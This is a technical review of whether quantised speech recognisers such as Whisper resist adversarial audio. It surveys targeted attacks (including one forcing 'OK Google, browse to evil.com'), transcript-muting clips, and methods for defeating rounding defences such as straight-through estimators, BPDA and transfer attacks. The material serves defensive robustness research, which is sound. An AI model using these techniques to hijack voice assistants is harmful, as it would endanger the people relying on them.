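# Quantised speech recognition models as a partial defence against adversarial audio

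## How speech recognisers, adversarial audio and low-bit models work

Automatic speech recognition converts recorded speech into text or into one of a fixed set of commands. The models that do this, called speech recognisers, are used in dictation, live captions and voice assistants. Modern speech recognisers are neural networks, which are long chains of multiplications and additions. The constants in these calculations, called weights, come from training on large collections of recordings.

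An attacker can add a faint signal, called a perturbation, to a recording so that a recogniser outputs a different sentence while a person still hears the original words. The altered recording is called adversarial audio. Engineers who put recognisers on phones, wearables and other small devices often store and compute the network's numbers at low precision, for example as 8-bit integers, to save memory and power. This rounding, called quantisation, discards fine detail. Because a faint perturbation resembles fine detail, a quantised recogniser might also resist adversarial audio with no extra work.

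### From sound to text

Recognisers usually take in speech as a waveform, a list of 16,000 measurements for each second of sound. At 16 bits, each measurement is a whole number between −32,768 and 32,767.

Many recognisers first convert the waveform into spectral features, which describe how much energy the sound has in each frequency band at each moment. For example, Whisper, an open-source recogniser from OpenAI, takes a 25-millisecond window of sound every 10 milliseconds and computes the logarithm of its energy in 80 bands (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022, *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*). The bands follow the mel scale, which spaces frequencies roughly as the ear does. One second of speech becomes 100 columns of 80 numbers. Two small filtering layers then halve the number of columns, so each represents 20 milliseconds.

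Other recognisers learn this first stage from data instead of using a fixed procedure. The wav2vec 2.0 encoder and Moonshine, a recogniser for small devices, both learn directly from raw audio. Feng, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested Moonshine alongside Whisper in *Edge-ASR*.

The main network turns the features into probabilities, and a decoder turns the probabilities into text. In a connectionist temporal classification (CTC) model, the network gives a probability for every character and for a "blank" at every time step. The decoder merges repeated characters and then deletes the blanks, so h‑h‑e‑l‑blank‑l‑o becomes "hello". Many sequences can produce the same sentence, and the sentence's probability is the sum of theirs. Greedy decoding takes only the most likely sequence, while beam search keeps several candidates. DeepSpeech, the target of the best-known attack on a recogniser, is a CTC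 model. Pizarro, Narasimhan and colleagues (2026) attacked a more recent CTC model, wav2vec 2.0, in *Precision-Varying Prediction (PVP)*.

In an encoder-decoder model, by contrast, the encoder processes the whole recording, and the decoder then produces the transcript one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Each token depends on the audio and on the tokens before it, and the transcript ends when the decoder produces a special end marker. Whisper is an encoder-decoder model that processes audio in 30-second segments and comes in sizes from 39 million to 1.55 billion weights.

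### Adversarial audio

An attacker adds a perturbation δ to the waveform x, so the recogniser receives x + δ. An untargeted attack succeeds if the transcript is wrong in any way, while a targeted attack must produce a particular sentence, t, which is much harder. Attacks also differ in the attacker's access to the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model completely and can compute gradients, which show how a small change to each sample of the waveform would alter the output. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit recordings and read the output.

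Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, gave the white-box targeted attack the form that most later work has kept. The attacker looks for the δ that solves

minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c · ℓ(x + δ, t), subject to dBₓ(δ) ≤ τ

The first term, ‖δ‖₂², is the sum of the squared samples of the perturbation, or its total energy. The second, ℓ(x + δ, t), is the CTC loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the recogniser assigns to the target sentence. It falls towards zero as that probability approaches one. The constant c sets how much extra noise the attacker will accept to make the target more probable. The side condition limits loudness by requiring that dBₓ(δ), the peak level of the perturbation relative to that of the speech in decibels, not exceed τ. The attack starts with a high τ, finds a perturbation that works, then lowers τ and tries again until it can find no solution.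 Every optimisation step sends gradients back through the network and the feature computation to the individual audio samples.

Carlini and Wagner attacked 100 recordings, using ten wrong target sentences for each. All the attacks succeeded, with a mean distortion of −31 dB, meaning that the loudest sample of the perturbation was about one thirty-fifth as large as the loudest sample of the speech. A refined loss function reduced the mean to −38 dB, but these quieter perturbations were only sure to work against greedy decoding. Under beam search, the transcript often moved towards the target without matching it. A perturbation made as small as possible can evidently fail when the computation changes slightly, as it does with quantisation. These attacks used audio files fed directly into the model; an attack through a loudspeaker and a microphone has further obstacles to overcome.

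The psychoacoustic attack hides the perturbation under the masking threshold, the level below which a louder sound at a nearby frequency makes a quieter one inaudible. *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding* (2018) introduced the attack, using the kind of hearing model found in MP3 encoding. *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition* (Qin, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) describes a two-stage version. The first stage finds a small perturbation that makes the recogniser output the target sentence. The second removes the limit on loudness and instead penalises the perturbation wherever it rises above the threshold.

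### Measuring errors and noise

The standard score for a transcript is the word error rate (WER):

WER = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) / number of words in the reference

If the reference is "turn the lights off" and the output is "turn lights of", the output has one deletion and one substitution against four reference words, so the word error rate (WER) is 50%. Insertions can raise the WER above 100%. WER also counts harmless differences in style as errors, which is why Radford and colleagues standardise spelling and formatting before computing it.

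In attack studies, the meaning of a WER depends on which sentence is the reference. A high WER against the true sentence means that the attack has done damage, while a WER of zero against the attacker's target means that it has succeeded completely. A defence can raise the WER against the target, and so spoil the attack, without recovering the words that the speaker said.

The character error rate (CER) applies the same formula to characters. The sentence error rate, the share of sentences with at least one error, is far stricter. Pizarro and colleagues report a WER of 2.03% and a sentence error rate of 24.08% for a 32-bit Whisper model on clean speech.

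Most studies report the size of the perturbation as a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), 20 · log₁₀(‖x‖₂ / ‖δ‖₂) in decibels. Higher values mean a quieter perturbation. At 0 dB the perturbation has as much energy as the speech, and at 35 dB it has roughly 3,000 times less. The segmental SNR computes the ratio in short frames and averages the results. It agrees better with human hearing, since noise is easier to notice in a quiet passage than under a loud vowel. Neither measure is interchangeable with the Carlini and Wagner figure, which compares peaks and has a minus sign.

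### Ordinary noise and deliberate attack

Whisper was trained on 680,000 hours of audio from the internet. *Automatic Speech Recognition in the Modern Era* (2025), a survey, attributes the model's tolerance of background noise and unfamiliar accents to the size and variety of that collection. This tolerance does not extend to faint adversarial perturbations.

Olivier and Raj (2022), in *There is more than one kind of robustness*, compared unquantised Whisper models with a Transformer recogniser trained only on LibriSpeech, a collection of read audiobooks. With white noise as strong as the speech, the multilingual Whisper-small had a word error rate (WER) of 52.0% against the true sentences, compared with 89.1% for the LibriSpeech model. Under an untargeted white-box attack at a signal-to-noise ratio of 35 dB, the WERs were 75.4% and 75.9%, so Whisper lost almost all of its advantage. The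 attack also harmed Whisper more than the white noise did, although the perturbation had only about 0.03% of the noise's energy.

Targeted attacks also work. Olivier and Raj tried to make models transcribe 17 recordings as "OK Google, browse to evil.com", and between 53% and 100% of the attempts produced that exact sentence, depending on the model. The larger multilingual models needed louder perturbations. In 2026, Pizarro and colleagues ran a similar test on 100 recordings, with a different target for each. When they ran Whisper in the same number format the attacker had used, all 100 attacks succeeded in two of the three formats they tried, and 92 succeeded in the third.

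An attacker can reuse one perturbation across many recordings. In *Muting Whisper*, Raina, Ma and colleagues (2024) trained one 0.64-second clip for each of eight Whisper models to make the decoder produce its end marker first. Placed before unseen speech, the clips left the transcript empty in more than 97% of cases, while a random clip had no such effect. These were also white-box attacks on digital files.

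### Rounding numbers to a grid

Quantisation replaces each number with the nearest value on a coarse grid. For evenly spaced values the rule is

q = clip(round(v / s), q_min, q_max), with v̂ = s · q

Here v is the original number, s the step size (the distance between neighbouring grid values), q the stored integer and v̂ the value it represents. Signed 8-bit integers run from −128 to 127. With a step size of 0.02, dividing 0.537 by the step size gives 26.85, which rounds to 27 and represents 0.54, an error of 0.003. *A White Paper on Neural Network Quantization* (Nagel, Amjad and colleagues, 2021) explains that rounding never moves a number inside the range by more than half a step. Numbers outside the range are clipped, which can cause larger errors. For example, 3.1 would need the integer 155, so it is stored as 127, which represents 2.54. A larger step size avoids clipping but makes the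 rounding coarser. Some schemes also add an offset, the zero-point, for values that are not centred on zero.

Quantisation can round both a network's weights and its activations. Weights stay the same for every recording, so engineers can round them once. Activations are the intermediate results that the network computes from each recording, so they carry any perturbation through the network. Static quantisation sets the activation step size in advance from sample recordings, while dynamic quantisation calculates it as the model runs. In a W8A8 model, both weights and activations are 8-bit integers. The hardware multiplies them, adds the products in 32-bit registers to avoid overflow, and rounds the result back to 8 bits for the next layer. A model with 8-bit weights and 16-bit activations needs the same storage for its weights but rounds its activations much more finely.

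Post-training quantisation rounds the numbers in a finished model, sometimes using a small set of recordings. Quantisation-aware training simulates the rounding during further training so the weights can adapt. It takes more effort and helps mainly at very low precision. Feng and colleagues found that every post-training method they tried failed with 2-bit weights.

Floating-point formats also round, but their values are unevenly spaced, with small gaps near zero and larger gaps between larger numbers. FP32 uses 32 bits. FP16 and BF16 both use 16, but BF16 keeps the wide range of FP32 and is less precise than FP16. Between 1 and 2, neighbouring FP16 values are about 0.001 apart and neighbouring BF16 values about 0.008. Results from switching between these formats are therefore not direct evidence about 8-bit integers.

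### Why developers quantise recognisers, and what it costs

Going from 32 to 8 bits cuts the memory for stored numbers by a factor of four, and Nagel and colleagues estimate that it cuts the computation for matrix multiplication by a factor of 16. For Whisper-small, Feng and colleagues calculate that the weights shrink from about 962 to 241 megabytes. Many low-power chips are built for integer arithmetic, which leaves little choice but to quantise. In *TARQ* (2026), a 16-bit version of the larger Whisper-large-v3 could not keep up with live speech on 16 processor threads, but a 4-bit version could on eight. Peak memory fell from 3.9 to 1.8 gigabytes.

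The loss of accuracy on ordinary speech is small at 8 bits. Feng and colleagues applied eight post-training methods to five recognisers and averaged the WER over seven datasets. Whisper-small scored 8.59% in floating point and between 8.44% and 8.64% as a W8A8 model. Whisper-tiny, which has far fewer weights, rose from 12.80% to between 12.94% and 14.04%. However, one of the eight methods raised Moonshine Base's WER from 9.99% to 38.87%, while the other seven kept it below 10.3%.

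In *Quantizing Whisper*, Söhler, Irigoyen and Kirkedal (2025) compared software libraries on Whisper-small, using the easier (clean) and harder (other) test sets of LibriSpeech. The table shows some of their post-training results.

| Format and library | WER, clean | WER, other | CER, other | Size reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 baseline | 3.48% | 11.88% | 3.62% | – |
| 8-bit integer, dynamic, PyTorch (CPU) | 3.72% | 13.67% | 4.21% | 57% |
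| 8-bit integer, dynamic, Quanto (GPU) | 3.41% | 10.65% | 3.29% | 57% |
| 8-bit integer/float, static, Quanto (CPU) | 5.95% | 15.92% | 5.03% | 57% |
| 4-bit integer, dynamic, HQQ (CPU) | 3.52% | 14.09% | 4.38% | 69% |
| 3-bit integer, dynamic, HQQ (GPU) | 4.11% | 12.93% | 3.77% | 71% |

Two models with the same nominal 8-bit format differ by three percentage points on the harder speech, so "8-bit Whisper" can refer to models that perform differently. Söhler and colleagues suggest that the Quanto version beats the baseline because mild rounding steadies the model's predictions. This explanation calls for caution because the same setting made Whisper-base worse on the harder set (14.72% against 12.87%) and Whisper-tiny slightly worse.

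Defences that deliberately disturb the input can greatly increase errors on clean recordings. When Olivier and Raj added random noise to the input of Whisper-base, the word error rate (WER) under a 35 dB untargeted attack fell from 90.3% to 35.6%, but the WER on clean recordings rose from 3.4% to 9.6%.

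## What rounding does to a perturbation inside a network

The argument for quantisation as a defence is that an attacker's changes are small, and rounding should remove any change smaller than half a step. *Quantum Parity Representations* (2026) describes a case in which this holds exactly because the clean value already lies on the grid, so any shift of less than half a step rounds back to that value. In that paper's tests on data of zeros and ones, classifiers that rounded their inputs were exactly as accurate as on clean data when an attacker could shift each input by up to 0.3.

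The activations of a speech recogniser do not meet this condition. Each is the result of many multiplications and additions and can fall anywhere between two grid values. If an activation lies close to the point where rounding switches from one grid value to the next, a tiny shift can move the rounded value by a whole step.

### A worked example

The figures in this example are an original calculation, not results from a published experiment. Suppose activations range from 0 to 6. This range is common because many networks for small devices use ReLU6, which sets negative values to zero and caps the rest at 6. An 8-bit grid over the range has 255 steps, so the step size s is 6/255, or about 0.0235. A perturbation shifts an activation by d = 0.005, well under half a step.

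If activations lie evenly within a step, the shift crosses a rounding boundary with probability d/s, or about 21%. The rounded value then moves by a whole step. In the other 79% of cases it does not move at all. Over many activations this gives

average shift = (d/s) · s = d = 0.005

root-mean-square shift = √((d/s) · s²) = √(d · s) ≈ 0.011

Rounding therefore leaves the average shift unchanged and roughly doubles the root-mean-square error, which was 0.005 before rounding.

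The average matters because the next layer adds activations together. An attacker chooses the perturbation so that many small shifts push these sums in the same direction. If 1,000 activations each shift by 0.005 and the next layer simply adds them, the total shift is 5. After 8-bit rounding, the total shift is still 5 on average. If the rounding errors are independent, they mostly cancel, and the standard deviation of the total is about 0.3.

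A coarser grid disturbs the attack more. With 3 bits, the range has seven steps of 0.857, and the standard deviation of the same total rises to about 2.1. The attacker can no longer rely on the result, but the coarse rounding also makes the model's ordinary calculations less accurate. 8-bit rounding hardly affects a perturbation that spans a step or two. For example, a shift of 0.05, about two 8-bit steps, has a root-mean-square size of 0.0506 after rounding.

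Random rounding also preserves a perturbation on average. In *Controllable Stochastic Quantization Encoding for Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) rounded each pixel of an image up or down at random, with probabilities that depend on how close it lies to each grid value. They prove that the expected result equals the original pixel. The expected difference between a clean and an attacked pixel is therefore the perturbation itself. The added randomness gave a little protection against a 50-step gradient attack, raising a normally trained network's accuracy from 0% to 6.36%, but its accuracy on clean images fell from 90.85% to 87.36%.

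Some activations lose the shift completely. An activation of exactly zero that moves to 0.005 rounds back to zero. An activation above 6 is clipped to 6 with or without the perturbation. An activation close to a grid value is near the middle of the interval that rounds to that value, so a small shift does not change the rounded result. If most activations fell into these groups, the network would filter out small perturbations well. However, a white-box attacker can compute which activations still respond and direct the perturbation at them.

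### Error amplification

A perturbation that starts below one step may not stay there, because each layer can enlarge the difference between clean and attacked activations. The Lipschitz constant k of a layer φ limits this growth. It is the smallest number for which

‖φ(a) − φ(b)‖ ≤ k · ‖a − b‖

holds for every pair of inputs a and b. When layers follow one another, their constants multiply, so the constant of the whole network is at most k₁ · k₂ · … · k_L.

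Small differences in the constant therefore have large effects over many layers. Twelve layers with a constant of 1.2 can enlarge a perturbation by a factor of up to 1.2¹², or about 8.9, while twelve with a constant of 0.95 must shrink it to at most 0.95¹², or about 0.54, of its original size. If the shift of 0.005 in the worked example grew by a factor of 8.9, it would reach 0.045, almost two 8-bit steps. The product is an upper limit, and random noise usually stays far below it. An adversarial perturbation can come closer, because the attacker searches for the directions that the network amplifies most.

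In *Defensive Quantization*, Lin, Gan and Han (2019) reported that ordinary quantised image classifiers did worse under attack than full-precision ones, a surprising result that they attributed to error amplification. They trained VGG-16 and a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and rounded the activations to between 1 and 5 bits, so their results do not include the 8-bit case. They used the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), an attack that changes every pixel once by a fixed amount ε (here 8, on a scale from 0 to 255) in the direction that increases the model's error. With 5-bit activations, accuracy on clean images hardly changed, but accuracy under attack was 25.3 percentage points lower than at full precision for VGG-16 and 9.2 points lower for the Wide ResNet.

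To find the cause, Lin and colleagues compared activations for 128 clean images and their attacked versions. They measured the distance between the two sets, relative to the size of the clean activations, before and after 3-bit rounding. After the first convolutional layer, rounding reduced the distance for small perturbations but increased it when ε was above 3. The distance also grew from layer to layer, and grew faster with fewer bits. So a perturbation small enough for rounding to remove at the input could become too large to remove deeper in the network.

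The reduction for small perturbations seems to conflict with the worked example, in which rounding always raises the root-mean-square error. This is probably because real activations are not spread evenly within a step. ReLU6 produces many values at or near zero, and a 3-bit grid rounds everything below 0.43 to zero. Eight-bit steps are about 36 times finer, so far fewer activations would benefit from this rounding.

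### Defensive Quantization

Lin and colleagues then tried to keep the perturbation small all the way through the network. For a layer that multiplies its input by a weight matrix W, the Lipschitz constant is the largest singular value of W, meaning the most that the matrix can stretch any vector. Calculating this value throughout training would take too long. Instead, they added a penalty, or regulariser, to the training objective:

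total loss = classification loss + (β/2) · Σ ‖WᵀW − I‖²

The sum runs over all weight matrices, I is the identity matrix, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If WᵀW equals I, W preserves the length of every vector. For convolutional layers, Lin and colleagues rearranged the filters into a matrix and applied the same formula. They also replaced the sum of two branches in a ResNet with a weighted average, because adding branches can itself enlarge a perturbation. The penalty pulls each layer's Lipschitz constant towards 1 but does not guarantee that it stays there.

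The table gives the accuracy of the Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 under the single-step attack, with β = 0.001 for Defensive Quantization.

| Activations | Ordinary training, clean | Ordinary training, attacked | Defensive Quantization, clean | Defensive Quantization, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 94.8% | 39.3% | 95.9% | 49.1% |
| 5 bits | 94.7% | 30.2% | 95.8% | 51.8% |
| 4 bits | 93.9% | 19.0% | 95.8% | 49.8% |
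| 3 bits | 92.8% | 14.1% | 95.6% | 51.3% |
| 2 bits | 84.9% | 8.5% | 95.6% | 50.4% |
| 1 bit | 42.0% | 9.0% | 95.8% | 51.3% |

Most of the improvement comes from the regulariser. At full precision, it raises accuracy under attack by 9.8 points, and rounding adds at most 2.7 more. The regulariser also made quantisation easier on clean images, since it keeps activations in a narrower range. With ordinary 4-bit training, capping activations at 1 instead of 6 lowered accuracy by 0.92 points, but with the regulariser, accuracy was almost the same with either cap.

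The method achieved little by itself against stronger attacks. Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats small gradient steps while keeping the total change within ε. With ε = 8, a normally trained network kept 1% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and one with Defensive Quantization kept 4%. On SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, accuracy was 5% and 10% respectively. Defensive Quantization helped more when combined with adversarial training, which adds attacked examples to the training data. It raised the accuracy of adversarially trained networks from 43% to 50% on CIFAR-10 and from 30% to 47% on SVHN. All these models with Defensive Quantization had 1-bit activations.

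Lin and colleagues also tested perturbations made on a separately trained VGG-16, to check that the defence did more than confuse gradient calculations. They report consistent gains, but in their detailed results, adding Defensive Quantization to normally trained CIFAR-10 models reduced accuracy under transferred PGD perturbations with ε = 8 from 64% to 50%.

### What later image studies confirmed and disputed

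Song, Fallon and Li (2020), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness in Weight-quantized Neural Networks*, repeated the experiments on ordinary quantised models and also found them more fragile. Their version of the remedy, Defensive Quantization, performed worse than the original paper had led them to expect, and its penalty required too much computation as networks grew deeper and wider.

Bernhard, Moellic and Dutertre (2019), in *Impact of Low-bitwidth Quantization on the Adversarial Robustness for Embedded Neural Networks*, objected that the evidence for amplification relied on a single-step attack. Their own CIFAR-10 models, with 2- to 4-bit weights and activations, were not clearly more fragile than full-precision ones. They kept 17% to 19% accuracy under FGSM, compared with 12% at full precision, and about 6% under a repeated version of the attack, compared with 7% at full precision.

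*Investigating the Impact of Quantization on Adversarial Robustness* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2024) provides the closest image evidence to a W8A8 recogniser. It applied post-training quantisation to ResNet20, a small image network, and attacked it with PGD at ε = 8. Rounding to 8 bits did not make an ordinary model robust, and its accuracy was 0.00% both at full precision and as a W8A8 model. Rounding also preserved the robustness of an adversarially trained model, which scored 46.43% at full precision and 46.58% as a W8A8 model.

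Against weaker attacks (ε = 1), however, Li and colleagues found that reducing activations to 2 bits raised accuracy under attack by 33.47 points. They attribute the contradictions in earlier work to differences in procedure, such as whether and at what stage researchers used adversarial training. Gorsline, Smith and Merkel (2021), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Quantized Neural Networks*, likewise found that quantisation can help or harm depending on the strength of the attack. The review *Relationship between Model Compression and Adversarial Robustness* (2023) lists both positive and negative results for plain quantisation.

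*David and Goliath* (2024), a study of networks for very small devices, disputes the fragility finding more directly. It used DeepFool, an attack that estimates the smallest perturbation needed to change a decision, and found that the average size of this perturbation grew as precision fell. But DeepFool relies on gradients, and if rounding makes them misleading, the attack can miss a smaller perturbation and overestimate the minimum.

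### Rounding weights instead of activations

Weight rounding, by contrast, produces a slightly different network. That network still processes every recording at full activation precision, so it has no threshold where a small change in the sound either disappears or becomes a whole step.

Song, Ranjan and Li (2021), in *Layer-wise Adversarial-aware Quantization Optimization for Improving Robustness*, separate the effects for one layer. Let x be the clean input, Δx the perturbation, W the original weights and ΔW the rounding error in the weights. The change in the layer's output is

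(W + ΔW)(x + Δx) − Wx = WΔx + ΔWx + ΔWΔx

WΔx is the perturbation passing through the original weights, as it would without quantisation. ΔWx is the error that rounding adds to clean inputs. Only ΔWΔx involves both the rounding and the perturbation, and Song and colleagues leave it out of their analysis because it is much smaller than the other two. Weight rounding therefore does not filter out a perturbation, so any protection has to come from the shift in the network's decisions.

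Bernhard and colleagues tested the two kinds of rounding separately, training a new CIFAR-10 model for each format. The table shows accuracy under attack. All three models scored 88% or 89% on clean images.

| Attack | Full precision | 4-bit weights | 4-bit weights and activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, one gradient step | 12% | 19% | 18% |
| FGSM repeated in small steps | 7% | 8% | 6% |
| Carlini–Wagner, gradient-based | 3% | 6% | 5% |
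| ZOO, estimates gradients from outputs | 0% | 0% | 73% |

The 73% in the last row reflects a failed search by ZOO, not strong protection. ZOO estimates gradients by moving the input slightly in each direction and comparing the outputs. When activations are rounded, a slight move often changes nothing and occasionally switches an activation by a whole step, so the estimated gradient is either zero or far too large. The Carlini–Wagner attack avoids this problem with a straight-through estimator, which ignores the rounding when calculating gradients, and it easily finds adversarial images for the same model. Bernhard and colleagues did not see this problem when only the weights were rounded.

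Li and colleagues found a similar difference under a weak white-box attack. Rounding activations to two bits improved accuracy by 33.47 points, but rounding the weights improved it by only 7.31. Speech models with 4-bit weights and floating-point activations should therefore be a poor guide to W8A8 models, even though both are called "quantised".

### Why quiet perturbations can break

Weight rounding can still stop an attack that barely succeeds. A classifier chooses the label with the highest raw score, or logit, and the margin is the difference between that logit and the next highest. According to *Boundary-Aware Quantization* (Kiselev, 2026), quantisation cannot change the label if no logit changes by more than η and the margin is greater than 2η, because the leading logit can fall by at most η and any other logit can rise by at most η.

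An attack that minimises its perturbation tends to stop just past the decision boundary, where the margin is close to zero, so even a slight change in the logits can restore the original label or produce a third one. Carlini and Wagner's quietest audio perturbations showed a similar weakness under beam search.

In Kiselev's experiments on CIFAR-10, rounding the weights to 6 bits lowered accuracy by only 0.29 points but changed 5.3% of all decisions and 24.5% of those with small margins. In a small network for handwritten digits, rounding the weights to 8 bits left every test label unchanged but still moved the decision boundaries. On a two-dimensional slice of the input space, the map of these boundaries differed from the original by 0.428, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). These were ordinary images, so the percentages do not predict how many attacks would fail.

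The attacker can respond by aiming for a larger margin. The Carlini–Wagner attack on images has a setting for this, κ. For an untargeted attack it minimises

max(logit of the true label − highest other logit, −κ)

together with the size of the perturbation. With κ = 0, the attack gains nothing by going beyond the boundary. With κ = 10, it continues until a wrong label leads the true one by 10. By Kiselev's condition, an attacker who expects logit changes of up to η needs a margin just above 2η.

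Bernhard and colleagues found that perturbations generally transferred poorly between models of different precision without an added margin. They suggest that rounding can map a clean and an attacked value to the same grid value, which cancels the perturbation's effect. They also found that the gradients of the different models pointed in almost unrelated directions. Increasing the margin κ, which they varied from 5 to 25, made transfer more successful but required more distortion. The exception was transfer to or from models with 1-bit weights and activations, where it was hard to find perturbations that were both strong and small.

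The training procedure probably explains much of this second finding. Bernhard and colleagues trained each low-precision network separately, so the models differed by much more than rounding. A W8A8 recogniser made by post-training quantisation starts from the original weights and stays close to them. Perturbations should transfer more easily from the original model to this one, particularly if the attacker has allowed some margin.

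### Weight error layer by layer

The error from rounding weights can grow through a network just as a perturbation does. Song and colleagues therefore apply the Lipschitz constant to ΔW, the matrix of rounding errors in the weights. The largest singular value of ΔW limits how much error the rounded weights can add for a clean input of a given size. An engineer can calculate this limit without test data and use it to choose a precision for each layer.

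In 2020, Song and colleagues rounded the weights of a Wide ResNet for CIFAR-10 to 3 bits and measured the error in the last five layers. In an adversarially trained model, the constant was above 2 in the final layer and below 1 in the four layers before it. This model also lost the most accuracy on clean images, falling from 87.27% to 19.84%, while a normally trained model fell from 95.00% to 47.92%. A third model, retrained to keep clean images further from decision boundaries, fell only from 93.77% to 90.14%. The larger margin gave little protection against a white-box PGD attack, under which the model's accuracy was 4.0% before rounding and 5.9% after.

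The 2021 method by Song and colleagues starts each layer at 1 bit and adds bits until two conditions hold. The constant of the rounded weights may exceed that of the original weights by at most 10%, and the constant of the rounding error must be below 0.3 for layers whose original constant is below 3, and below 1.5 for the others. Song and colleagues chose these limits by experiment and give no theoretical justification for them. The method tries both evenly spaced and logarithmic grids and keeps the one with the smaller error.

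On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model, the method gave 4 bits to the first two layers and the last layer, and 2 or 3 bits to the rest. Accuracy on clean images was 81.8%, compared with 87.3% at full precision and 33.9% for the better of two uniform 3-bit versions. Under white-box PGD, accuracy was 48.6% for the layer-wise model and 46.8% for the full-precision model. The method thus preserved the robustness from adversarial training, and the small gain is weak evidence that the rounding itself helped. The problem may hardly arise at 8 bits, since Li and colleagues saw almost no loss in an adversarially trained W8A8 model.

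### What is different about speech

All these experiments used image classifiers, which produce one label per image. A speech recogniser produces a sequence, which changes how rounding and perturbations interact. The points below are inferences from how recognisers work, and the figures are again illustrative.

Whisper represents 30 seconds of audio as 1,500 positions, each with many activations. A perturbation can spread over all of them, which gives rounding errors many opportunities to cancel. But a targeted attack must get every token of its sentence right. If each of 20 tokens independently had a 95% chance of surviving rounding, the whole sentence would survive only 36% of the time. Quantisation could therefore spoil many exact matches while leaving most of the attacker's words in the transcript. The attacker could respond by raising the margin of the weakest tokens.

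Recurrent networks, such as the one in DeepSpeech, apply the same weights at every time step and carry their internal state forward, so any growth in the state compounds over time as well as across layers. A factor of 1.02 per step becomes about 7.2 after 100 steps, while a factor of 0.98 becomes about 0.13. An error in the recurrent weights also affects every step. The standard attention operation in transformers such as Whisper multiplies activations by one another, so it has no finite Lipschitz constant that covers all possible inputs. The regulariser in Defensive Quantization would need changes to bound the amplification in such a model.

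Decoding can erase an error or enlarge it. If a perturbation or rounding error does not change the token Whisper chooses, it can affect later predictions only through the encoded audio. If the token does change, every later prediction also starts from different text. One changed token can therefore ruin a targeted attack, but it can also turn a slight disturbance into a badly wrong transcript. CTC models do not feed their output back in this way, and their merging step absorbs some changes.

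In many Transformers, a few activations are far larger than the rest, and a single grid that covers them all needs a larger step size. If the range in the worked example stretched from 0 to 60 instead of 0 to 6, the 8-bit step size would be 0.235. A shift of 0.005 would then cross a boundary only about 2% of the time, but each crossing would be ten times larger, and the root-mean-square error would rise to about 0.034. Engineers avoid such coarse steps because they also damage ordinary transcription. They can clip the largest values or give groups of activations their own step sizes. Both measures restore a fine grid for most activations, which preserves more of the perturbation along with the speech.

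## Attacking quantised speech models: fair tests and results

A quantised recogniser may withstand an attack because no small perturbation changes its output, or because the attack failed to find one that does. The second case offers little protection, since a better attack may succeed. The two are easy to confuse when testing quantised models, because rounding disrupts the gradients that most attacks use.

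### Gradient masking

The graph of a rounding function is a staircase, with a slope of zero on every stair and an undefined slope at the jumps. A white-box attack finds the gradient by multiplying the slopes of all the operations between the waveform and the output, so one zero slope makes the whole product zero. In a W8A8 model, every path from the sound to the output passes through rounded activations, so the exact gradient gives the attacker no direction to follow. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), for example, would multiply ε by the sign of zero, which is zero, and return the recording unchanged. The model would then score the same under attack as on clean speech, however fragile it was.

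Rounding a model's activations can give an attacker misleading gradients, a problem researchers call gradient masking. Rounding only the weights does not cause it, because the weights are constants when the attacker computes the gradient and the activations still vary smoothly with the sound. That explains why Bernhard and colleagues saw misleading gradients only in models with rounded activations. An ordinary gradient attack is therefore a reasonable test of a recogniser with 4-bit weights and floating-point activations, but not of one with 8-bit weights and 8-bit activations (W8A8).

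### Attacks that work around rounding

The straight-through estimator is the simplest remedy. The attacker runs the model with its real rounding but calculates gradients as if rounding had a slope of 1 inside the grid's range and 0 outside it, where values are clipped.

A toy model shows why this works. Let the output be y = 3 · Q(2x), where Q rounds to the nearest multiple of 0.5. At x = 0.3, the model rounds 0.6 to 0.5 and gives y = 1.5. The exact slope is zero, and raising x to 0.35 does not change y. The straight-through estimate of the slope is 3 · 1 · 2 = 6. If x rises by 1, to 1.3, the model rounds 2.6 to 2.5 and gives y = 7.5, an increase of exactly 6. The estimate is wrong for tiny changes but good over several rounding steps. It also works for a network with many activations, because rounding does not change their average shift.

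Backward-pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) extends the idea to any operation without a useful gradient, such as audio compression. The attacker runs the real operation f in the forward direction and uses the slope of a smooth substitute g, with g(v) ≈ f(v), in the backward direction. The straight-through estimator is the case g(v) = v. A closer substitute for rounding with step size s is

g(v) = v − (s/2π) · sin(2πv/s), with slope 1 − cos(2πv/s)

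This slope is 0 at the grid values, where rounding is flat, and 2 halfway between them, where rounding jumps. Its average is 1.

Expectation over transformation (EOT) deals with randomness. If a defence makes a random choice r each time it runs, such as which way to round, a perturbation that works once may fail the next time. The attacker instead minimises the average loss over the possible choices and estimates its gradient from N random draws:

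(1/N) · Σ ∇ℓ(f_r(x + δ), t)

Averaging 25 independent draws cuts the random error in the gradient to a fifth. A W8A8 model with fixed step sizes gives the same output every time, so attacking it does not require EOT. But an attacker who does not know which step sizes a device uses could average gradients over several plausible quantised copies.

The easiest approach is a transfer attack, in which the attacker makes the perturbation on the full-precision model, where gradients are exact, and submits the result to the quantised one. For a recogniser such as Whisper, whose original weights are public, this requires no access to the device running the quantised model. A successful transfer proves that the quantised model is vulnerable, but a failed one is weaker evidence that it is robust, because the perturbation may have only just crossed the original model's decision boundary.

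Gradients may be masked if a single-step attack does more damage than a repeated one, or if an attacker who can only query the model does better than one who knows it. Masking is also possible if accuracy does not fall towards zero as the permitted perturbation grows, since a large enough change can replace the speech altogether. Accuracy that stays level or rises under attack is a reason to suspect that the attack's search for a perturbation is failing.

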